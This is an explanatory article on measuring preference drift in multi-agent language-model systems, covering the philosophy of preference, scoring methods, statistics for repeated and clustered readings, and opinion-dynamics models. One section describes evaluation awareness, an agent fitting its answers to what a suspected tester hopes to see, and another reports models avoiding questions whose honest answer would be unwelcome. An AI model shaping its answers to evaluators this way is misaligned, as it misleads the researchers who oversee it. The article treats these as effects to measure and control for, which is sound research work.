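# Preference drift in multi-agent AI systems: whether interaction changes what agents say they prefer, and how to measure it

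## What a stated preference is and what could change it

Preference drift is a systematic change over time in an AI agent's measured preferences that is larger than random variation would produce. The term applies whatever the cause. Drift matters most in multi-agent systems, where several AI agents exchange messages while they bargain, plan or work on a shared task. After such an exchange, an agent may answer a question about its preferences differently than before. The other agents may have caused the difference, but so may several unrelated factors.

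In an invented example, a town has money to divide between repairing a library roof and building a footbridge. A researcher asks an agent how it would split the money, and the agent says it would give 60% to the library. The agent then discusses the question with three other agents. When the researcher asks again, the agent says 45%.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads the text so far as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numerical parameters that training adjusts and that stay the same during a conversation. The context is the text the model reads before it produces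 its next answer.

On its own, such a program only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that puts instructions at the top of the context, passes in messages from people or other agents, carries out commands the model writes (such as a web search or a bank transfer) and adds the results to the context. Many agents also have a memory, which is a store of notes, some of which the software copies into later contexts. The instructions may include a persona, which is a role, character or opinion for the agent to take on and can be as short as "you are a cautious town treasurer". The word "agent" refers to the model together with its instructions, its current context and any memory or tools.

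So the three other agents' messages reach the first agent as text in its context, and perhaps also as notes in its memory. They don't change its weights, and anything the conversation does change, it changes through the context or those notes.

### Preferences, beliefs and choices

*Preferences* (Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, 2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone ranks one thing above another. In the example, the agent ranks whole splits, placing 60/40 above 50/50, 45/55 and the rest. A value, for example that public libraries matter, is more general and needs no comparison. Beliefs concern how things are and can be mistaken, whereas a preference that the world doesn't match is only unsatisfied.

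A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and it can change with expectations about others even when preferences don't. The philosopher Francesco Guala, in *Preferences*, describes two neighbors who give nothing toward a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but expects nobody else to give. Vince hates Christmas fairs. If they came to expect contributions, only Tony would start giving. The budget agent could be in Tony's position. If the town loses the money unless all four agents name the same split, the agent may say 45/55 only because it expects the others to.

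An agent's stated preference is what it says it prefers when asked, while its revealed preference is what its choices indicate when they have consequences. Researchers disagree about what counts as a consequence for a language model. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, with their answers to concrete scenarios, such as steering a car toward one pedestrian or five, which they called revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenario answers are just as hypothetical as the general ones. In their own experiments, 20 models had to perform the tasks they picked, such as sorting the shorter or the longer of two word lists. This is closer to a real choice, but a model has a stake in it only if it minds the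 work, which the experiments were partly meant to find out. For the budget agent, a revealed preference would be how it splits the money when it controls the town's account and its transfers go through.

Even a real transfer would need interpreting. In another of Guala's examples, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. An observer who sees them eat at the same place cannot tell their preferences apart without knowing what each believes.

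The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret what people say they prefer. Their statements can be treated as introspective reports, which draw on privileged access to their own minds, or as verbal behavior like any other behavior. The second interpretation is safer for language models because it assumes nothing about whether a model can inspect itself. Researchers can then try to explain why a model answers "45/55" without first deciding whether the answer is a sincere report.

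### Basic and derived preferences

In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones, which others call basic or intrinsic. A preference is basic when none of the agent's other preferences, together with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. In their example of a derived preference, someone offers you one of two lottery tickets, and you have no preference until you learn that the left-hand ticket is the winner. Your new preference for that ticket derives from what you just learned and your existing preference for winning over losing.

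Some arithmetic shows how easily the two get mixed up. Let the agent give the library $x$ percent of the money, and suppose that each further dollar does less good than the one before, so that the agent rates a split by

$$V(x) = v_L\,p_L \ln x + v_F\,p_F \ln(100 - x).$$

Here $v_L$ and $v_F$ stand for how much the agent cares about the library and the footbridge, and $p_L$ and $p_F$ for how likely it thinks each project is to succeed. The best split gives the library

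$$x = 100 \cdot \frac{v_L\,p_L}{v_L\,p_L + v_F\,p_F}$$

percent. If the agent cares equally about both ($v_L = v_F = 1$) and puts the chances of success at 0.9 and 0.6, it says 60/40.

One of the other agents then mentions a survey that found rot in the roof timbers, and the first agent lowers $p_L$ to about 0.49. Its best split becomes 45/55. It would reach the same split if its beliefs stayed the same but the conversation lowered $v_L$ from 1 to about 0.55, meaning it had come to care less about libraries. The budget question therefore can't distinguish learning a fact from a change in basic preference, but asking how the agent would split the money if both projects were certain to succeed can. An agent that had only learned about the rot would answer 50/50, as it would have before the conversation, while one whose basic preference had changed would answer roughly 35/65.

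Strohmaier and Messerli point out that information can also change a basic preference. In their example, an outgoing person receives a letter about the death of someone close and no longer cares for company. The letter conveys a fact, but the loss of interest does not follow from it the way wanting the left-hand ticket does. A vivid story about a drowning at the river crossing might affect the budget agent in either of these ways, or in both. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues add in *Preference Change* that preferences can shift when nobody can specify or measure any change in belief.

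The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried in 1977 to explain away basic change altogether. They argued that apparent changes of taste, including addiction and fashion, come from stable tastes combined with changing prices and information. On their account, a person who stops wearing shoulder pads wanted social distinction all along and has noticed that shoulder pads no longer provide it. Someone could likewise say that the budget agent always preferred whatever split the group would find fair, and learned from the conversation what that was. A problem with this approach is that it can explain any change of preference. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the hidden goods and extra assumptions it needs can be as ad hoc as the taste changes it removes. They also report the philosopher Richard Bradley's opposite doubt, that even preferring chocolate to strawberry ice cream depends on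 beliefs, so perhaps no preference is basic. For an experiment, it may be enough to call a preference basic to the extent that it survives changes in the beliefs the researcher can vary.

A researcher also can't infer much about the rest of a ranking from one answer. *From Belief Revision to Preference Change* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson, 2009) models preference change on formal theories of how people revise beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a difficulty for this approach with brands of mustard. If someone who used to rank three brands A, B, C comes to like C better than A, B could now be last or in the middle. Likewise, when an agent has come to rank 45/55 above 60/40, a researcher still doesn't know where it ranks 50/50, and so has to ask about several comparisons.

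### Five explanations of the changed answer

The table gives the library's average share, in percent, over many runs of the example, assuming only one explanation applies. A run is one complete conversation among the group and counts as one observation. Every agent's average starting share is 60.

| Explanation | Asked again, no discussion | After discussion, in public | After discussion, in private | In private, signs of a test removed |
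|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reconsideration or the agent's own text | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Compliance | 60 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Private change | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Answer fitted to a suspected evaluator | 60 | 45 | 45 | 60 |

The same agent with the same context can give different answers because its tokens are drawn at random. Wang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. If an agent's answers scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 14, so a drop of 15 is unremarkable. If only this random variation is present, the average change over 100 runs should be within about 3 points of zero. The order of the options can also bias answers, and repeating the runs with the same layout doesn't remove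 that bias. Several of the 20 models strongly favored whichever option came in a particular position, so a researcher who lists the library first in the question asked before the discussion and second in the one asked after could mistake this bias for drift.

Reconsideration means that the agent changes its answer because someone asks again, or because of text it has written itself. Gu and colleagues recommend a fresh session for each question asked through a chat interface, because a model tends to stay consistent with earlier answers it can still read. That tendency would keep the budget agent at 60. Other effects push toward a different answer. A repeated question can look like a hint that the first answer was wrong, and an agent that writes a page arguing for the footbridge has that page in its context from then on, whether or not other agents took part. A no-interaction control, a matched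 run in which the same agent answers the same questions without hearing from anyone, can check for reconsideration. The agent needs to write about as much as it would in a discussion, or the control won't capture the effect of its own text.

With compliance, the agent goes along with the others in public but would answer differently in private. Researchers test for it by comparing the public answer with a private one, collected in a separate call to the model and never shown to the group. The private call has to include the transcript of the discussion. Otherwise, the researcher is questioning the agent as it was before the conversation and will get 60/40 whatever happened in the discussion.

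If the private answer has moved too, and the control has not, the discussion has probably changed more than the public answer. The private change should depend on what the other agents said. Three agents who argue for the library should raise the library's share, while an equally long discussion about the weather should not affect it. The change should also appear in answers to related questions and in actual transfers of money. It can still be a change in belief, so the question about certain success is needed here.

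Asking for an answer in private does not rule out the last explanation, evaluation awareness, because a private call hides the answer from the other agents but not from the researcher. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. An agent that suspects a test may work out what the tester hopes to see. Wang and colleagues regard this as a smaller threat to their own results than to many evaluations, since it is far from obvious which answers to their choices would count as right. The budget question has no right answer either, but asking it both before and after a discussion suggests that a reasonable participant would listen and change its answer. To test for this effect, researchers vary the signs of an experiment while keeping the discussion the same (a later section covers the evidence). The control in the table's first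 column can also mislead, since some agents take a repeated question as a sign of an experiment.

These explanations can operate together. Suppose the control averages 55, the private answer 50 and the public answer 45. If the effects add up, reconsideration, something in the discussion and compliance each account for 5 points of the 15-point drop. Each of those figures still includes any effect of the agent's guesses about the researcher.

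### Whether fixed weights rule out a change of preference

One objection to the whole inquiry is that a model with fixed weights is a fixed function from contexts to probabilities of answers, so conversation changes only its input. On this view, an agent that answers the budget question differently after several pages of discussion has not changed its preference, because the same model would have given the second answer at any time if it had received the question and discussion together.

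The premise is correct, but the usual reply is that it concerns the wrong thing, because the preference belongs to the agent and the agent includes its context. This reply needs an account of preference, and Guala provides one. In his account, a system is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if its causal properties mean that those circumstances cause the behavior. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water. He argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can realize them. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused it ever since, first from a gut feeling, then after deliberation, and then out of habit. It is fair to say that he has preferred not to eat it throughout. Guala extends the account to committees and robots. In a language-model agent, the mechanism would be the weights together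 with the text in its context, so a change in the text can change what the agent is disposed to choose.

Experiments show that text in an agent's context can reorder its choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a score to each task. When they gave Gemma-3-27B an evil persona, its scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with its scores without a persona prompt, though the weights were the same. Even the instruction "you adore cheese" shifted choices about cheese tasks. The researchers also looked for a set of preferences underlying all the personas and found no clear sign of one, which makes it hard to say which preferences belong to the weights themselves. But they wrote these instructions to produce a particular character, so the results leave open whether ordinary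 messages from other agents also reorder choices.

The objection may also rule out real cases of preference change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which a person's evaluation of every complete way the world could be never changes. This evaluation determines her conditional preferences, which are what she would prefer if she accepted some proposition. When she accepts the proposition, those conditional preferences become her actual ones. Jeffrey meant this to describe preferences changing, even though everything that could be called the function stays fixed. A defender of the objection can answer that all the changes in Jeffrey's model are derived, and that conversation with a fixed AI model can produce only derived changes. The cheese instruction is a difficulty for this answer because it conveys no fact about cheese.

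Some philosophers deny that machines have preferences at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that mentalists take preferences to be states of mind, which they think machines, like plants and institutions, lack even if they can make choices. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a middle position, that ordinary practice gives defeasible grounds for ascribing beliefs and desires to language models, but it is far more cautious about ascribing consciousness. A mentalist can still accept all the measurements as measurements of changes in choice behavior.

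Stability is a more practical worry, because a disposition that disappears when the researcher rewords the question is hardly a preference. Gu and colleagues found that minor changes in a prompt often reversed a model's choice, while Wang and colleagues found that more capable models choose more consistently. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models' dispositions to act are robust enough for the models to count as having desires, and judge the data inconclusive.

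It is disputed whether a single entity persists through a conversation and so could change its preference. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that none does, since data centers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may each process one step of the same exchange, with only a textual record carrying over. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that he is looking for the character inside the model. They locate it in the conversation, as a pattern that makes the exchange predictable and can survive a change of hardware, though they offer this view as plausible, not proven. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise says people talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation's memory thread, and credits it with "quasi-desires". If Birch is right, "the agent changed its preference"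 is shorthand for a difference between successive processing events that share a transcript.

Someone who accepts dispositions, stability and persistence still has to decide whether the discussion is part of the agent or part of its circumstances. If it is part of the agent, the agent's dispositions have changed. Otherwise, an unchanged agent is responding to new circumstances, as salt does when someone adds water. Guala's account works with either choice. The choice probably has to depend on which later answers the transcript affects. It behaves like part of the agent if it keeps shaping answers to new and unrelated questions, and like part of the question if it affects only the next reply.

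## How preferences are scored and followed over time

To find out which later answers a conversation affects, researchers have to ask an agent the same questions repeatedly and score its answers. They can ask in several ways, but whichever they use, they can miss a real change in preference or mistake something else for one.

### Agreement scales

On an agreement scale, an agent rates a statement from, say, 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, so researchers word some of the statements the opposite way. Suppose the budget agent rates "The town should put the library first" at 6 and "The library can wait" at 3. The midpoint of the scale is 4. The agent is therefore 2 points on the library's side for one statement and 1 point on its side for the other, out of a possible 3 points each:

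$$\frac{(6-4)+(4-3)}{6} = \frac{2+1}{6} = 0.50.$$

The score ranges from −1 (entirely against the library) to 1 (entirely for it). After the discussion, the agent gives ratings of 5 and 4, and its score drops to (1+0)/6 = 0.17. If the discussion had only made the agent more agreeable, it might have given 7 and 4, and the score would have stayed at 0.50.

An agent that rates both statements 4 gets the same score, zero, as one that rates both 7, so the separate ratings are worth keeping. The score is also coarse, so the drop from 0.50 to 0.17 looks large even though each rating changed by only one point.

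Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, used a personality questionnaire called the BFI-10. It has ten statements, two for each of five traits, and each is rated from 1 to 5. The agents discussed budgets, which the questionnaire never mentions, so it could detect changes beyond that topic. But psychologists validated it on people, and a model may have seen it in training.

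Zheng and colleagues score drift by adding up the absolute changes in the five traits. An agent that rises by one point on extraversion and falls by one on openness has a drift of 2. Ignoring direction stops opposite changes from canceling out, but it also means random variation always pushes the score above zero.

### Forced choices and budgets

In a forced choice, the agent must pick one of two options. Researchers can turn many such picks into a score for each option. Wang and colleagues, who had 20 models choose between tasks, fitted the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B when A comes first is

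$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\alpha)}}.$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of the options, and $\alpha$ is the bias toward the option that comes first. Wang and colleagues report the scores and the bias in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a position bias of 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1 in favor of whichever task came first. Including $\alpha$ corrects for the bias on average, but answers this lopsided contain little information about the tasks. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases.

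Forced choices also hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The models gave one of these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. An agent with no real preference between the library and the footbridge can switch sides for trivial reasons. Conversely, an agent whose probability of choosing the library falls from 95% to 60% will still usually choose it, so a researcher who asks only once before and once after the discussion will probably see no change.

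A budget allocation shows the strength of a preference in a single answer. Zheng and colleagues had agents divide 100 points among five areas, such as workforce training and data infrastructure. Because the shares must add up to 100, a gain for one area forces a loss elsewhere, so changes in the five shares are not independent findings. Agents may also favor round numbers. One agent moved from 25/30/15/10/20 to 30/25/20/10/15, all multiples of five. If agents round like this, a preference could shift by a point or two without changing the reported shares. And, as the library example showed, a budget depends on both what an agent cares about and what it expects the money to achieve.

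### Free text read by another model

Agents that work together mostly write prose. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics and used a separate language model to score each message from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The scorer received only the topic, the meaning of the two ends of the scale and one message. It didn't receive the writer's persona or declared position, so it couldn't infer the score from them.

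A scorer of this kind measures the position a text expresses. An agent that has picked up a more forceful style from the others may get a more extreme score even if it would still divide the money as before. The scorer also makes mistakes, especially on matters of interpretation. When Wang and colleagues had 20 models label the same 514 questions, their agreement averaged 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.30 on how ambiguous a question was.

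The scorer should also have no part in the discussion. Fadel and colleagues tested three ways to preserve differences of opinion, and in two of them the scorer's readings helped determine what the agents saw or which replies were kept. They acknowledge that the measured gains from those two methods are not independent of the scorer.

Researchers can avoid a scorer by comparing the wording of agents' answers directly. Zheng and colleagues asked agents to describe their views in free text, but only 14% of the answers gave all five budget shares, so they measured how many words the agents had in common instead. The measure is imperfect because, as they note, part of the overlap comes from agents picking up each other's vocabulary when they talk.

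### Choices the agent must carry out

Wang and colleagues had each model do the work it chose. Each model made 900 choices between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Half of these choices involved tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, and half involved creative ones, such as writing crossword clues. Each model also made 900 choices between questions to answer and 720 between professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark.

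The models usually picked the short version more often when the task was tedious. Nearly all of them liked "leisure" questions best. The researchers had derived these questions from what models wrote when they could write about anything. The most and least popular types of question were typically more than 600 Elo points apart, enough for a model to choose the more popular one 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's score by about 310 points, so a model that would otherwise choose the question half the time would choose it about 14% of the time.

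The results don't show that a model would give up anything else to get the task it prefers. A study of drift should give each choice to a fresh copy of the agent, because the work from earlier choices would otherwise stay in its context.

### How far stated and revealed preferences agree

Wang and colleagues didn't measure how well models' statements match their choices, because they didn't also ask the models to rank the tasks without doing them. Gu and colleagues did compare the two, though their "revealed" choices were made in the hypothetical scenarios described earlier. They wrote 23 general questions and asked the models each one in ten paraphrases. The share of answers that favored a principle, such as saving the greater number of lives, was the model's stated preference. They then measured the share of concrete scenarios in which the model followed the same principle, and took the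 absolute difference between the two shares.

Gu and colleagues found an average difference of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete reversal). For GPT-4.1, the difference ranged from 0.06 on one moral dilemma to 1.00 on one question about risk. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

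These averages probably overstate the disagreement. If a model followed a principle half the time in both settings, and each share came from ten independent answers, chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.18. Some of the paired questions are also about different things. One general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenarios are about which of two partners "Peter" or "Kate" likes. A model could hold a belief about people in general and answer differently about Peter or Kate without contradicting itself.

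Agreement also depends heavily on which answers the researcher allows. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values twice for each model, once from general comparisons and once from 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the general comparisons, which limited that ranking to its firmer preferences. But when models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many fell to zero or below because they took sides too rarely to produce a reliable ranking.

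A different approach is to ask a model what trade-off it makes and check the answer against its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had four models diagnose conditions such as diabetes or defer the decision. They also asked the models how likely each patient was to have the condition, and how bad a missed diagnosis was compared with a false alarm. The trade-offs the models reported matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while trade-offs inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%. The inferred trade-offs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. For Llama 4 Scout, the reported trade-off matched almost as many decisions as the inferred one (60% against 61%). The researchers also found that including a probability in the question made models defer less often, so a small addition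 to the question can change the preference it seems to reveal.

Two further studies suggest that orderly answers may be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 15 standard tests of preference and had them play three games that set private gain against the interests of others or the environment. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others.

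*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) ranked outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, and the rankings predicted 94% of the pairwise choices held back for checking. The models were then told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models were able to write better.

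Researchers therefore can't infer a change in what an agent does from a change in what it says. The budget agent's agreement score may fall while its transfers from the town's account stay the same, or its transfers may change while the score doesn't. To claim that both have changed, a researcher has to measure both before and after the discussion.

### Repeated readings

Before looking for drift, researchers need to know how much an agent's answers vary when nothing has happened between tests. Zheng and colleagues gave the BFI-10 twice to 24 agents in each of two scenarios, with no discussion in between. Only one agent in one scenario and five in the other got the same trait scores both times. The average drift was about 1.2 and 1.0 points, so a study without this baseline could report a one-point drift that was entirely random.

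Researchers can remove this noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. When Zheng and colleagues did this, agents that had no discussion gave identical answers both times. However, this setting hides a drop from 95% to 60% in the probability of choosing the library, and it makes a drop from 51% to 49% look like a complete reversal. Researchers can instead ask several times and average the answers. Averaging four independent answers halves the standard deviation, and averaging a hundred divides it by ten.

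*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to judge how much repetition a test needs. This is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between groups of results. If each group holds an agent's repeated attempts at one task, a low value means that most of the variation comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task, not from differences between tasks. The same calculation works for repeated answers to a set of preference questions.

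Researchers need to keep the questions out of the conversation, or an agent's earlier answers may influence its later ones and the other agents' replies. They can copy the agent's context when they measure, ask the copy the question, record the answer and discard the copy. Zheng and colleagues kept their questions about the agents' views out of the conversation and the agents' memory. Fadel and colleagues logged the positions that agents declared but never showed them to any agent, including the one that wrote them.

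Researchers need repeated readings if they want to know how a preference changed as well as by how much. One reading before and one after can't distinguish a library share that falls gradually from 60 to 45 from one that drops to 45 after a single message, or one that falls to 30 and recovers to 45. Fadel and colleagues took a reading in each of ten rounds and found that their methods for preserving differences of opinion mostly delayed the loss of those differences by about one round. Readings at the start and end alone would have shown only that more difference remained.

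More readings also mean more chances of a false positive. If each of ten independent readings has a 5% chance of looking unusual when nothing has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

### Why eight agents are not eight observations

Agents in the same run read each other's messages. If one agent makes a memorable argument for the footbridge in round two, it can influence every agent's answers, which then partly reflect the same chance event. Treating the answers as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

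The design effect measures the size of this error. It is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\,r,$$

where $m$ is the number of agents in each run and $r$ is the intraclass correlation, this time with runs as the groups. With eight agents and $r = 0.129$, it is $1 + 7 \times 0.129 \approx 1.9$. Forty agents in five such runs are then worth only about 21 independent ones. Adding agents to a run doesn't help much, because with this $r$ a single run can never be worth more than $1/r$, or about eight independent agents, however many take part. The way to get more evidence is to do more runs.

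Zheng and colleagues' estimate of $r$ = 0.129 was the highest of four and came from a condition in which the agents never interacted, so it isn't evidence that interaction makes agents dependent. The two conditions with interaction gave −0.079 and 0.034. With only five runs of eight agents, an estimate of $r$ would have a standard error of about 0.09 if the true value were zero, so 0.129 could easily be chance.

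Low estimates of dependence among the interacting agents don't establish that they are independent either. Suppose all the agents move toward the library in half the runs and the same distance toward the footbridge in the other half. A drift score that ignores direction, like the main one Zheng and colleagues use, would be the same in every run, so it would show no dependence even though the agents in each run moved together. The better reason to count a run as one observation is that its agents share a history.

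Even a simulation with many agents gives a small sample if each run counts as one observation. Zheng and colleagues had three runs per condition for some comparisons. There are 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if every run in one condition shows more drift than every run in the other. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated online forum with the same settings and different random seeds, which is enough to estimate how much the outcome varies by chance.

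### Catching a slow change

Drift can be slow enough that no single reading looks unusual. A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, adds up small deviations in the same direction until they are too large to ignore. The researcher first expresses each reading as a deviation $z_t$ from the baseline average, in units of the baseline standard deviation. The sum starts at zero and follows the rule

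$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

The allowance $k$ is the amount of deviation to disregard at each reading. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the budget agent's baseline preference for the library is 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the researcher wants to detect a fall. The table uses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 2.

| Reading | Library share (%) | Standardized deviation | Cumulative sum |
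|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 49 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 46 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 48 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth reading, even though none of the five is as much as 1.5 standard deviations below the baseline. To detect a rise as well, the researcher would keep a second sum with the signs reversed.

A threshold of 2 catches drift early but gives frequent false alarms, about one every 40 readings for a stable agent whose readings are independent and normally distributed. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces false alarms to fewer than one every 300 readings, but if the deviations in the example stayed at 1.2, the alarm would come three readings later. Real readings of one agent are rarely fully independent because they share most of their context, and this can make false alarms more common. The alarm also does not show the cause, so a no-interaction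 control needs the same monitoring.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, a single number for monitoring groups of agents at work. The index combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. Three measures of response consistency together carry 30% of the weight. Three measures of tool use together carry 25%, as do three measures of coordination between agents. The last 20% goes to output length, new types of error and how often humans have to intervene. An agent's first 20 interactions serve as its baseline. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

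Rath simulated 847 workflows, modeled on the behavior of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, with synthetic labels for correct answers. Drift affected 53.2% of the simulated financial analysis systems within 500 interactions, and tasks succeeded 50.6% of the time in drifting systems, compared with 87.3% in stable ones. The limitations section mentions data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, but the methods section describes both the workflows and the time periods as simulated. The rates therefore depend on how Rath modeled the agents and don't measure how often real agents drift.

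The index could still be useful with real data, but it would be a poor detector of preference drift. None of its 12 measures records what an agent prefers. The weighting can also hide a serious failure. If all three coordination measures fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. One of those coordination measures is how often the agents reach unanimous or near-unanimous decisions, and more agreement is scored as more stable. That measure would therefore rise if a discussion led all four budget agents to favor the footbridge.

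## Formal models of how agents influence one another

Measuring an agent's stated preferences repeatedly gives a curve of how they change over time. Researchers in opinion dynamics write simple rules for how people influence one another and work out what curves those rules would produce. The best-known rules are older than language models, but researchers now fit them to conversations between AI agents to estimate how strongly the agents influence one another.

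### Three classical models

Suppose three agents discuss the town budget and start with agreement scores of −0.6, 0 and 0.9, where a positive score favors the library. Let $x_i(t)$ be agent $i$'s score after round $t$, so $x_i(0)$ is its starting score.

In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions it hears:

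$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s opinion. An agent can give weight to its own opinion ($w_{ii}$). No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every weight is 1/3, all three agents move to (−0.6 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.1 and stay there. If they all give the third agent a weight of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, they agree on 0.3 instead.

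The Friedkin–Johnsen model (1990) adds stubbornness. Each agent keeps some weight on its starting opinion, however long the discussion lasts:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-s_i)\,x_i(0).$$

The susceptibility $s_i$ lies between 0 (the agent never moves) and 1 (the DeGroot model). With $s_i = 0.5$ and equal weights, the first agent moves to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.25. The other two move to 0.05 and 0.50. The average is still 0.1, so later rounds give the same three numbers, and the gap between the extremes stays at 0.75, half its initial value of 1.5.

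In bounded-confidence models, agents heed only views near their own. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version (2002) is

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t),$$

where $N_i(t)$ is the set of agents, including $i$ itself, whose scores are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_i(t)$, and $|N_i(t)|$ is how many there are. If $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the first two agents heed each other and meet at −0.3, while the third hears nobody close enough and stays at 0.9. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the middle agent links the other two, and all three agree on about 0.08 after two rounds. Castellano (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, reviews this model along with a variant by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, in which agents meet in pairs.

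| Agent | Start | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Bounded confidence ($\varepsilon$ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Second | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

### Fitting the models to conversations

To fit one of these models, researchers score what the agents say in each round and search for the weights that best reproduce the scores. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model discuss a made-up question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. The researchers assigned the copies starting stances ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative, and a separate model scored the sentiment of their messages.

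He et al. fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models to the opinions of agents running on five language models. The total error of the DeGroot fit ranged from 0.009 for DeepSeek V3 to 1.10 for Mistral Large, and the total error of the Friedkin–Johnsen fit ranged from 0.11 to 1.65. Average susceptibility was between 0.82 and 0.98, so the agents seemed to give little weight to their starting opinions. He et al. conclude that the agents largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, except for Mistral Large.

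However, they had written the prompts to imitate the two models. They instructed each agent to combine the others' messages with its own previous opinion, and in the Friedkin–Johnsen runs the software also kept each agent's first opinion in its context. The good fits therefore show that most of these agents can average opinions when told to, but not that they would do so without the instruction.

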